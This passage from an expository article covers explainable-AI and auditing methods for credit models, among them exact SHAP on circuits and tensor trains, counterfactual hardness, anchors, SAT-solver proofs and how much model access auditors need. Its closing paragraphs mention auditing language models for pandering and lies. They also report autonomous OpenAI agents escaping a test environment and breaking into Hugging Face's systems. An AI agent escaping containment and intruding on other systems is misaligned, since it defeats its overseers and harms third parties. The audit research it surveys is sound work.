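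The second way of writing the toy classifier, (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), is not deterministic, because (1,1,1) makes both parts true. Each part has a probability of 1/4, so adding them gives 1/2 instead of 3/8. The sum counts (1,1,1) twice. We can avoid this by writing the classifier as

x1 AND (x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3))

The two inputs to the OR gate can no longer both be true, so their probabilities can be added. NOT x2 AND x3 has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and adding the 1/2 for x2 gives 3/4. The AND gate multiplies this by the 1/2 for x1, giving 3/8.

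SHAP needs more than this one average, because it also requires the expected label for every set of features held at the applicant's values. Computing each of these separately would take 2^n calculations. But the weight of a set in the SHAP formula depends only on its size, so the algorithm can add up the expected labels for all sets of the same size. It stores these totals for each gate. For the applicant (1,1,1) they are:

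| Part of the circuit | 0 features held | 1 held | 2 held | 3 held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 | 1 | – | – |
| x2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 | – |
| NOT x2 AND x3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | – |
| OR gate | 3/4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Whole circuit | 3/8 | 7/4 | 5/2 | 1 |

The totals for x2 go up to two held features because both inputs to the OR gate must cover the same features. The algorithm therefore replaces x2 with x2 AND (x3 OR NOT x3), which has the same value. It can then fill in the OR row by adding the two rows above it.

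At an AND gate, the algorithm considers each way of dividing the held features between the gate's inputs. Suppose two features are held in the whole circuit. If both feed the OR gate, the result is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. If one is x1 and the other feeds the OR gate, the result is 1 × 2 = 2. The total is 5/2, which matches the sum of the expected labels found earlier for the three pairs, 1 + 1 + 1/2.

To find the SHAP score of x1, the algorithm computes the totals for the other two features twice, with x1 fixed at 1 and then at 0. The first run gives 3/4, 2 and 1, and the second gives only zeros. Without knowing x1, the totals are halfway between, so revealing it adds 3/8, 1 and 1/2. The SHAP weights for sets of size zero, one and two are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3:

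1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/24

This is the score found earlier from the six orders. The method saves nothing with three features, but with 40 it needs at most 41 totals per gate instead of a pass over more than a trillion sets. Arenas and colleagues extend the algorithm to features with more than two values. They also prove that both properties of the circuit are necessary in general, since computing SHAP scores becomes #P-hard if either is missing.

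### Decision trees and TreeSHAP

Every decision tree can be converted into a circuit of this kind, because each record follows exactly one path and no path needs to check the same yes-or-no feature twice. Program A refuses applicants on two paths. One requires high debts and a missed payment, and has a probability of 1/4. The other requires high debts, no missed payment and a short history, and has a probability of 1/8. Since the paths don't overlap, the probability of refusal is their sum, 3/8.

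TreeSHAP uses the same principle. It follows the tree's branches and tracks how sets of held features affect the result, without listing every set. A tree with 1,000 end points has 1,000 paths to follow, whether the records contain 20 features or 200.

However, Arenas and colleagues report that the tree algorithm Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020 is incorrect, a problem that Van den Broeck and colleagues pointed out. The version that averages with training counts has a weakness that we can see in Programs A and B. Suppose that in the training data, missed payments and short histories always occur together, in half the records at each level of debt. For the applicant (1,1,0), we hold the high debts and the long history fixed and leave the missed payment unknown:

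- Program A checks the missed payment first. Half the training records at that point had one, so the expected label is 1/2.
- Program B checks the history first and follows the branch for long histories. None of the training records there had a missed payment, so the expected label is 0.

Intervention gives the first answer and conditioning gives the second. If half of all applicants have high debts, the score of her long history is 0 for Program A and −1/6 for Program B, even though the programs always return the same label. A fast algorithm that reads the internals can therefore lose the main advantage of a behavioural score. TreeSHAP's interventional version avoids this because it takes replacement values from reference records instead of from counts at the branches.

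### Which other models are fast

Recent research has extended the list of models with fast exact algorithms. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study *tensor trains*, models that store a small table of numbers for each possible value of each feature. To get the output for a record, a computer picks one table per feature and multiplies them in order. The toy classifier needs these:

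| Feature | Table if the value is 1 | Table if the value is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | row (1, 0) | row (0, 1) |
| x3 | column (1, 1) | column (1, 0) |

For a random applicant, we average the two tables for each feature. The averages are 1/2, the row (1/2, 1/2) and the column (1, 1/2), and their product is 1/2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/8. To hold a feature at the applicant's value, we use the table for that value instead of the average.

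Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact SHAP takes polynomial time for tensor trains and that many processors can share the work efficiently. Each round multiplies neighbouring pairs of tables and halves the length of the chain, so a chain of 1,024 tables takes ten rounds. The researchers show how to convert decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and some simple networks that read sequences into tensor trains. Their method also allows some dependence between features, such as when each feature's distribution depends on the previous feature.

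An *ensemble* combines the outputs of many trees. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), computing exact SHAP scores for an ensemble takes polynomial time if it returns a number, but is hard if it returns a class, even with independent features. When the output is a sum over trees, each feature's SHAP score is the sum of its scores for the separate trees. This no longer holds when a threshold turns the sum into a class.

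Logistic regression has a similar problem. Its weighted sum is as easy to explain as any linear model. But Marzouk and colleagues cite proofs that exact SHAP is intractable for a single sigmoid neuron with yes-or-no inputs, which is a logistic regression that returns a probability. A lender can therefore read every coefficient and still have no fast way to compute exact SHAP values for the probability. It could explain the weighted sum instead, but the applicant would then learn what contributed to her points rather than to her estimated risk.

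Marzouk and colleagues examine *binarized* neural networks, whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. Computing exact SHAP values is hard even with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output) if that layer can be arbitrarily wide. If the width is fixed, computing them takes polynomial time however deep the network is. The time to convert a network into a tensor train grows roughly with R^W, where W is the number of neurons in a layer and R is the number of inputs that must have the right sign before a neuron switches on. This factor is 1,000 when W = 3 and R = 10, even if the network has hundreds of inputs, but about 97 billion when W = 13 and R = 7.

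### Translating a neural network into a circuit

Bertossi and León measured how much time a circuit can save. They trained a binarized network to predict whether house prices in a Californian district were above or below average. It had 13 yes-or-no inputs, one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron. They translated it as follows:

1. They described each neuron by the number of inputs that must have the right sign. For example, a neuron with weights −1, −1 and +1 and a constant of 0.16 switches on when at least two of its three inputs match the signs of their weights.
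2. They substituted the descriptions of the hidden neurons into that of the output neuron and simplified the result. In a small example with four neurons, only a short formula remained: the network returns 1 when at most one of its three inputs is true.
3. They converted the formula into a decision diagram, and the diagram into a deterministic and decomposable circuit.

For the housing network, producing the formula took 1.3 hours, and converting it into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Bertossi and León then computed all 13 SHAP scores for 100 districts, assuming that all records were equally likely:

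| Method | Time for 100 cases | Average per case |
|---|---|---|
| Network as a black box | 7.7 hours | 277 seconds |
| Circuit, using its structure | 4.2 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

The scores were identical, as they should be for two representations of the same function. The circuit was 110 times as fast as the network, or between five and six times as fast if we include the translation. At these rates, translating the network saves time overall after about 17 cases. A bank that explains thousands of refusals would benefit, but using the network directly would be quicker for a single applicant.

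The black-box program computed and stored the labels for all 2¹³ = 8,192 possible inputs before it calculated any scores. That is so few queries that nearly all of the 7.7 hours must have gone into adding up stored labels, so the saving did not come from making fewer queries. A program that applies the SHAP formula literally, recalculating every average for each feature, looks up about 20.7 million labels per case.

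Someone with the same stored labels and no access to the internals could do the sums much faster. For each feature in turn, the program would take every pair of table entries that differ only in that feature, keep the entry with the district's own value, and replace the other with the average of the two. After 13 rounds, or about 106,000 small steps, the table would contain the expected label for every set of held features. The 110-fold gain is therefore partly due to a slow way of adding up the labels.

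The circuit also had more than twice as many nodes as the table of labels had rows. Someone without access to the internals could have queried all 8,192 inputs, written the results as a large decision tree, and run the fast algorithm on that tree. Access to the internals becomes essential when a classifier has too many possible inputs to list but still has a small circuit.

The experiment doesn't show that larger networks can be translated this way. In the worst case, the time to produce the formula grows exponentially with the size of the network. The final conversion depends on the formula's *tree-width*, a measure of how interconnected its variables are. Bertossi and León expect tree-width to be small in general, but it was 12 for the housing network, the highest possible value for 13 variables.

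### The cost of finding responsibility scores

RESP is manageable only while contingencies stay small. With no limit on their size, it can become very hard to compute.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, we can confirm that a contingency of three features works by running the classifier before and after changing the feature in question. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard. No polynomial-time method is known for any of them.

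Bertossi proves that for some classifiers that run in polynomial time, it is NP-complete to decide whether a feature's x-Resp score exceeds a given threshold. The proof builds on a known result that responsibility can be this hard to compute in databases. It turns each fact in a database into a yes-or-no feature, so deleting a fact corresponds to changing its feature from 1 to 0. The classifier returns 1 if a certain query is still true of the remaining facts. Bertossi measures the size of the problem by the length of the record plus the number of possible records, but a computer could check a complete list of records in time proportional to the list's length, so the result makes more sense if we measure size by the number of features alone.

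### The cost of finding counterfactuals

Access to the internals is also no guarantee of finding the nearest counterfactual quickly. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results for different models:

| Classifier | Finding one counterfactual with minimal changes |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time |
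| Single linear classifier | polynomial time |
| Monotone classifier | polynomial time, but see below |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier with yes-or-no features | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |
| Sum of decision trees | NP-hard |

For a decision tree, a developer can count how many of the applicant's values would have to change to reach each end point with the other label. In Program A, the applicant would get a loan with one change, to low debts, or with two changes, to a clean payment record and a long history. For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, the developer can rank the possible changes by how many points each would take off and make the largest ones first. Neither method works for an ensemble, because a change that helps with one member may hurt with another.

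The entry for monotone classifiers holds only if "minimal" means that every change is necessary. Such a counterfactual is easy to find, even with queries alone. For the toy applicant, we start from (0,0,0), which the classifier approves, and restore her original values one at a time as long as she still gets the loan. Restoring the high debts gives (1,0,0), which the classifier still approves. Restoring either of the other two values would now lead to a refusal, so we stop. Both remaining changes are necessary, but (0,1,1) is nearer because it needs only one change.

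Finding the nearest counterfactual for a monotone classifier can be much harder. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has both warning signs from any pair on a list. An applicant with every warning sign has to clear at least one from each pair, and her nearest counterfactual clears as few as possible. Finding it is the minimum vertex cover problem, with warning signs as vertices and pairs as edges. This problem is NP-hard even when the lender's whole list is visible.

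In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove more generally that finding a smallest or nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for a classifier given as a known logical formula. Checking that a proposed counterfactual flips the label is easy, but checking that no nearer one exists is co-NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer, which here is a nearer counterfactual. An applicant can therefore easily verify that a suggested change would work, but verifying that it is the smallest one is hard in general.

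In the worst case, even a nearly optimal counterfactual is hard to find. Artelt and colleagues study Wachter and colleagues' version of the search, which minimises the error in the output plus a penalty for the changes. They prove that, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor of 2^n of the best result, where n is the size of the model. This holds for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, and it still holds if n is replaced by any polynomial in n. Their proofs encode a hard logic puzzle in a model, so that finding a good counterfactual would solve the puzzle.

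A lender's model may be much easier to search than these constructions. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that methods without guarantees often find useful counterfactuals, and suggest studying average cases instead of worst cases. Their proofs assume yes-or-no inputs, and much less is known about continuous features such as income. But excluding unrealistic applicants may make the search harder. Even for a single linear classifier, finding the nearest plausible counterfactual can be NP-complete if a separate neural network determines which records are plausible.

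### Reusing parts of a calculation

Access to internals can still save time when a model has no structure that allows a fast exact algorithm. Many hypothetical inputs differ from the applicant's record in only one or two features, so most of the calculation is the same each time. A program that can read intermediate results can store the ones that don't change and recompute only the rest, a technique called *partial evaluation*.

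The reconstructed FICO model runs eleven logistic regressions for each record, one for each subscale and one for the final risk. For the refused applicant with an external risk estimate of 61, everything except the estimate contributes −0.82 to the final total. To test an estimate of 81, a program with access to the internals recalculates only the estimate's own contribution and adds it to the stored −0.82. This takes two regressions, or at most three when two features change. An outsider who sends the same altered record as an ordinary query makes the model run all eleven.

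In an ensemble of trees, the program can skip every tree that doesn't check a changed feature. In Bertossi and León's neural network, changing one input requires 13 small adjustments to the stored sums in the hidden layer, instead of 169 multiplications. But the change can switch any of the 13 neurons on or off, so the next layer may need recalculating. The saving is smaller in a deep network, where the program may have to redo most of the work after the first layer.

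Partial evaluation makes each run faster but does not reduce the number of runs. With enough features, searching every combination of changes is still impractical, even if each test is five times as fast. The technique does not require the owner to disclose the model. A lender could run the search on its own computers, reuse the intermediate results there and send an auditor only the outputs.

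## What can be proved and what can only be estimated

An auditor who receives only outputs can sometimes prove with two queries that a feature matters. The toy classifier refuses (1,1,0) and grants a loan to (1,0,0). These records differ only in the missed payment, so the missed payment affects some decisions, whatever the program looks like inside. Proving that a feature never matters is much harder, because the claim covers every record. Other common claims are just as lopsided:

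| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| x2 can affect the label | One pair of records that differ only in x2 and get different labels | Every such pair getting matching labels |
| {x1, x2} is sufficient for refusal | A refusal for every record with x1 = x2 = 1 | One such record getting a loan |
| (1,0,0) is a nearest counterfactual for (1,1,1) | A refusal for every nearer record | One nearer record getting a loan, here (0,1,1) |

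Some claims about every relevant record cover few enough records to check them all. In the credit model with 23 features of eight values each, 161 queries are enough to prove that changing any single feature would not get an applicant the loan. But with 30 yes-or-no features, proving that one feature never matters requires comparing 2²⁹ pairs of records, about 537 million, and proving that five features form a sufficient set requires checking 2²⁵ records, about 34 million.

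### One record in a billion

Suppose a lender's classifier has 30 yes-or-no features and refuses everyone, except that a programmer has added a line granting a loan to one particular combination of values. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824. If an auditor queries a million random records, the probability that she misses the exception is

(1 − 1/2³⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.9991

So more than 99.9% of the time she sees a million refusals, as she would with a classifier that has no exception. Choosing the records more cleverly doesn't help, because each refusal rules out only the record she tried. If the exception was placed at random, the probability that she hasn't found it after q different queries is 1 − q/2³⁰. Someone with the source code could find the extra line by reading it.

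*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* states that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. This is a little too strong for yes-or-no features, since eight queries reveal everything about the toy classifier's behaviour. It is right for claims about every value of a continuous feature, because there are always untested values between the tested ones.

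### What 3,000 draws establish

Random queries can show that exceptions are rare. Suppose the auditor holds some of an applicant's features fixed, redraws the others 3,000 times independently, and gets the same label every time. If the chance of a different label on each draw were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which is just under 5% for p = 0.1% and smaller for larger p. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance of a different label is below about 0.1%, however many features the classifier has and however complicated it is.

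Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 draws. Lowering it to one in 2³⁰ would take about 3.2 billion draws, three times the number of records that exist.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the auditor drew from. Suppose the 30 features are warning signs and only a record with none of them gets a loan. An auditor who tosses a fair coin for each feature will almost never draw that record, although it may describe a third of the lender's real customers.

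### What monotonicity adds

If the auditor knows that an additional warning sign never turns a refusal into a grant, one query can replace the billion. She submits the record with no warning signs, and if the classifier refuses it, it must refuse everyone. She can also test a sufficient set for a refusal with one query, by keeping only the applicant's warning signs that are in the set.

*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic procedure by Dana Angluin that uses this shortcut to find a minimal sufficient set. The procedure tries releasing each feature once, so it needs at most n queries for n features. The paper's own algorithm needs on the order of k⁸ × log n queries, where k is the largest number of features that any record needs for a sufficient set. Ignoring constants, it needs fewer queries than Angluin's procedure only above about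 3,000 features if k = 2 and about 110,000 if k = 3, so it would not help with a credit file. The paper's guarantee for nearest counterfactuals also depends on monotonicity.

Without monotonicity, the number of queries grows at least as fast as 2^k. Blanc and colleagues prove the same lower bound for someone who knows that the classifier is monotone but has only random labelled examples. Applicants who pool their past decisions are in this position.

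An auditor generally has to rely on the lender's claim that a classifier is monotone. If the claim is false, the auditor may query the spotless record, get a refusal, and wrongly certify that the classifier refuses everyone, even though it accepts the planted exception.

### Anchors

An explanation that guarantees the outcome can also be too long. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine an approved loan applicant whose explanation needs six conditions to guarantee approval. Two of them alone, an income of at least 65K and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, leave a 2% chance of refusal. Many applicants would prefer the shorter explanation.

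Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, looks for such rules using queries alone. A rule's *precision* is the share of the records satisfying it that get the applicant's label, and its *coverage* is the share of all records that satisfy it. In the toy model with fair-coin features, the rule "high debts" has a precision of 3/4 and a coverage of 1/2. Adding "missed payment" raises the precision to 1 and lowers the coverage to 1/4.

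Anchors estimates a rule's precision by drawing records that satisfy the rule and counting how many get the same label as the applicant. It adds conditions until the estimate passes a threshold the user sets. In the toy model, with a threshold of 95%, it would extend "high debts" to "high debts and a missed payment" and stop.

The search can always reach the threshold, because a rule that fixes every feature has a precision of 1. But the rule is not guaranteed to be short. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, point out that the search can return a rule containing a large share of the features when two would be enough. This can happen when features matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 features returns 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ. Fixing x1 alone leaves the precision at 1/2, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature,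 so a search that adds one condition at a time has nothing to guide it. If it breaks ties at random, it will add over 300 features on average before it reaches either x1 or x2.

### Guarantees for most applicants, or for each one

The method that Blanc and colleagues propose instead comes with guarantees on both precision and length. It imitates the classifier with a decision tree but works out only the applicant's own path:

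1. It uses queries to estimate which feature, once fixed, would make the label most stable when the other features change at random.
2. It fixes that feature at the applicant's value and repeats the first step until the path ends.
3. It draws random records that share all the fixed values and checks that nearly all of them get her label. If they don't, it reports failure.

Suppose a user tolerates an error of 5% and wants the method to succeed for 90% of applicants. The proof then requires a tree that disagrees with the classifier on at most 0.25% of applicants. Even if those disagreements cluster on a few paths, the paths with a disagreement rate above 5% can contain at most 5% of all applicants (0.25% divided by 5%), which is within the 10% allowed. The length of the explanation depends on the tolerances and on how many features a sufficient set needs on average, but not on the total number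 of features.

The guarantee assumes yes-or-no features and an applicant drawn at random from all possible records. With the classifier that has the planted exception, the method would output "no feature matters" for almost every applicant, an explanation that is wrong for one record in a billion. For the one applicant who gets the loan, it would report failure.

Koriche and colleagues offer a guarantee for each applicant. Their explanations are short weighted sums, in which at most k weights can differ from zero and the contributions must add up to the model's output. If the model assigns an applicant an interest rate of 8%, the explanation might be that her low debts contribute −3 points and her short credit history +11. The method queries the model on records near hers, in which each feature keeps its value with a probability that depends on a setting the user chooses.

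They want a low *relevance error*, which measures how much the output varies among records with the same weighted sum as hers. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the share of those records that get a different label. Minimising it is intractable for neural networks in general, even with access to the whole network. They therefore minimise the *fidelity error*, which measures how badly the sum predicts the output across all nearby records. They prove that the relevance error is at most the fidelity error divided by the probability that a nearby record keeps all k features. If k is 5 and each feature keeps its value 88% of the time, that probability is 0.53, so the relevance error is at most 1.9 times the fidelity error.

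An auditor has to estimate the fidelity error from a sample. With 100 features and k = 5, their formula requires about 2.9 million queries to limit the sampling error to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Multiplying that sampling error by 1.9 leaves about 19 percentage points of doubt about the share of records with a different label. The formula requires so many queries partly because its guarantee covers every possible explanation of that size at once, and Koriche and colleagues found that much smaller samples work in practice. Once the auditor has settled on one set of features, she can test it with 3,000 fresh draws.

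### Proof by solver

A developer who can read the model can sometimes prove a claim about every record without trying each one. The developer writes the classifier as a logical formula, then adds the values in the claimed sufficient set and the condition that the label differs from the applicant's. A *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, finds a record that meets these conditions or proves that none exists.

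To check {x1, x3} in the toy model, the developer gives the solver three statements: the classifier refuses exactly when x1 AND (x2 OR x3) holds, x1 and x3 are both 1, and the label is "granted". Since x1 and x3 are both 1, the classifier must refuse, which contradicts the third statement. The solver finds this contradiction without trying any value of x2. In a large model, one such contradiction can rule out millions of records.

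To find a minimal sufficient set, the developer starts with all the applicant's features and tries to delete them one by one. For (1,1,1) the solver runs three times:

| Feature to delete | Record to look for | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Granted, with x2 = x3 = 1 | (0,1,1) | Keep x1 |
| x2 | Granted, with x1 = x3 = 1 | None exists | Delete x2 |
| x3 | Granted, with x1 = 1 | (1,0,0) | Keep x3 |

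The result is {x1, x3}. Trying to remove x3 before x2 would have given {x1, x2}. One pass is enough because a feature that is necessary in a larger set is also necessary in any sufficient subset of it.

The solver would also find the planted exception in the 30-feature classifier, because the extra line is part of the formula. Program C adds five points for the applicant's district and then subtracts them. If the developer used the solver to search for two records that differ only in district and get different labels, it would prove that none exist. That proof concerns the program's behaviour, so it would not show that the program read the district. It also covers only the version of the model that the developer encoded, which may differ from the one the lender runs.

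Finding a minimal set takes at most one solver run per feature, but each run can take exponential time in the worst case. Arenas and colleagues report that solvers have worked well on tree-based models, which are often of moderate size in this field. Koriche and colleagues note in their survey of earlier results that finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still for random forests and neural networks.

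ExplAIner, the query language that Arenas and colleagues published in July 2026, works with partial records such as (1,1,?), which leaves the credit history unspecified. The test AllPos is true if every way of completing the partial record gets the label 1, and AllNeg is true if every way gets the label 0. The user can also compare partial records by which values they fix and how many. To explain why (1,1,1) was refused, she can ask for a partial record that agrees with the applicant's record, passes AllPos and fixes as few values as possible. Both (1,1,?) and (1,?,1) qualify.

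FOIL, an earlier language that treats the model as a black box, cannot express this request for a smallest set, even for decision trees. In ExplAIner, answering a fixed yes-or-no question takes a fixed number of solver calls regardless of the model's size, while computing an explanation takes a number that grows polynomially. Both results require AllPos and AllNeg to be quick to check, which they are for decision trees and deterministic, decomposable circuits, but not for neural networks in general.

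### Checking explanations without seeing the model

A loan applicant can't run a solver on a model she has never seen. She has only the label and explanation the lender gave her, and the lender may prefer explanations that make its decisions look fair.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether applicants could check such explanations by pooling their labels and explanations. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that it refuses everyone with high debts and a missed payment. An approved applicant with both would disprove this. If a quarter of all applicants have both, about 25 of every 100 pooled records test the claim.

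In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region around the applicant's record and a simple rule meant to imitate the classifier there. The explanation fails if the rule and the classifier disagree on more than a fraction γ of the people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that fail, but she sees only a random sample of people, with their labels and explanations.

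The number of people she needs depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the method needs a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also give a method for which a sample on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the relative leeway in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share. If γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term is 40,000 when the smallest region holds a quarter of the population, but ten billion when it holds one person in a million.

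Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population that lies on three concentric spheres, with one label on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either mislabels at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 23 features, that is at most one person in 31 billion.

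Real credit data may not look like this, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that when a table has few features, anchors can cover enough people to be checked. Their framework does not apply to SHAP, because a SHAP score doesn't come with a region or a rule. They conclude that the only solution is to give the auditor more access to the model. But the auditor in their framework cannot choose any records. An auditor who could create realistic records inside a region and query the classifier on them would not have to wait for applicants who happen to fall there, so ordinary black-box access may be enough for this check.

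Correct explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) finds that in theory the reduction varies widely between explanation methods, though in experiments every type reduced the number of queries significantly on average. An applicant has most reason to worry about incorrect explanations, which *XAudit* leaves to future research.

### When an explanation rules anything out

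Even an honest explanation may reveal little about how a model treats other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what the recipient already knows about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. Many trees are consistent with her own prediction, and fewer are also consistent with her explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions for a random sample of other people. For continuous features, they prove the following:

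| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable models, even with a limit on the gradient | Models with limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP (by intervention) | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
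| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth and continuous models | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth and continuous models |

The negative results have similar proofs. A deep enough tree can give any labels to a finite sample of other people and still produce the required explanation through tiny adjustments elsewhere. Explanations for any finite number of people don't help either, provided that, for anchors, the rules don't overlap.

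Queries alone cannot, in general, establish that an anchor is perfect or that a counterfactual is the nearest, because each is a claim about every record in a region. If a counterfactual is the nearest, every record closer to the applicant must have the applicant's label. Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods do not guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest.

Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it excludes something with certainty. A SHAP score might still make some behaviour less likely, but they leave such reasoning to future research. The results for trees don't carry over to yes-or-no features like those of the toy classifier. For models that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid, SHAP is informative if the data cover the whole grid. The researchers suggest giving recipients additional facts, such as a limit on the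 tree's depth. An applicant would have to trust the lender about the limit, or rely on someone who has seen the tree.

### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues, mainly about large AI models, that auditors should often have access to a model's internals. An auditor limited to queries sees outputs only for the inputs she thinks of trying, and a developer who knows the tests can correct those outputs without fixing the underlying fault. Gradients let an auditor search for failures much more efficiently, and training the model further on a few examples can uncover harmful abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. She may also need training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access.

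Internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries she can only collect examples, but with access to the internals she can test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal signals if a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, pandering is much less likely. This is not proof, and according to the paper, such tools are imperfect and thorough analysis of large networks remains an open problem.

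*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum and full access as often unnecessary. Queries provide evidence about the system itself, whereas an auditor who reads the training code has to infer what the resulting model will do. The paper concedes that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

It proposes treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting hypothesis is the legal presumption. If the law presumes that a lender ignores applicants' addresses, the auditor has to find a change of address that flips a label, and two queries can be enough. If the law presumes the opposite, the lender has to show that such changes are rare, and 3,000 draws without a flipped label are evidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

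How much access helps depends on what the auditor wants to find out, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many layers of a model each could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They tested three tasks:

- To estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access.
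- To detect whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different input, access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most.
- To detect lies by four language models, the first hidden layer of access was crucial, while more queries and larger auditors helped modestly. For kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, deeper access did not always help.

The first result is unsurprising given sampling theory, since a gap between two averages is easy to estimate from outputs. In the second task, the outputs themselves are unreliable. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers for the first two tasks, with only five inputs in the first, so the amounts of access and data may not apply to a bank's model. They suggest that auditors who cannot get access to a model's internals could sometimes negotiate for more queries or computing power instead.

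The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access: queries with minimal information about the model, partial access, and full access with comprehensive information. They would reserve the highest level for cases such as a model with a step change in capabilities.

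*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation carried out after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they could not query the main model involved.
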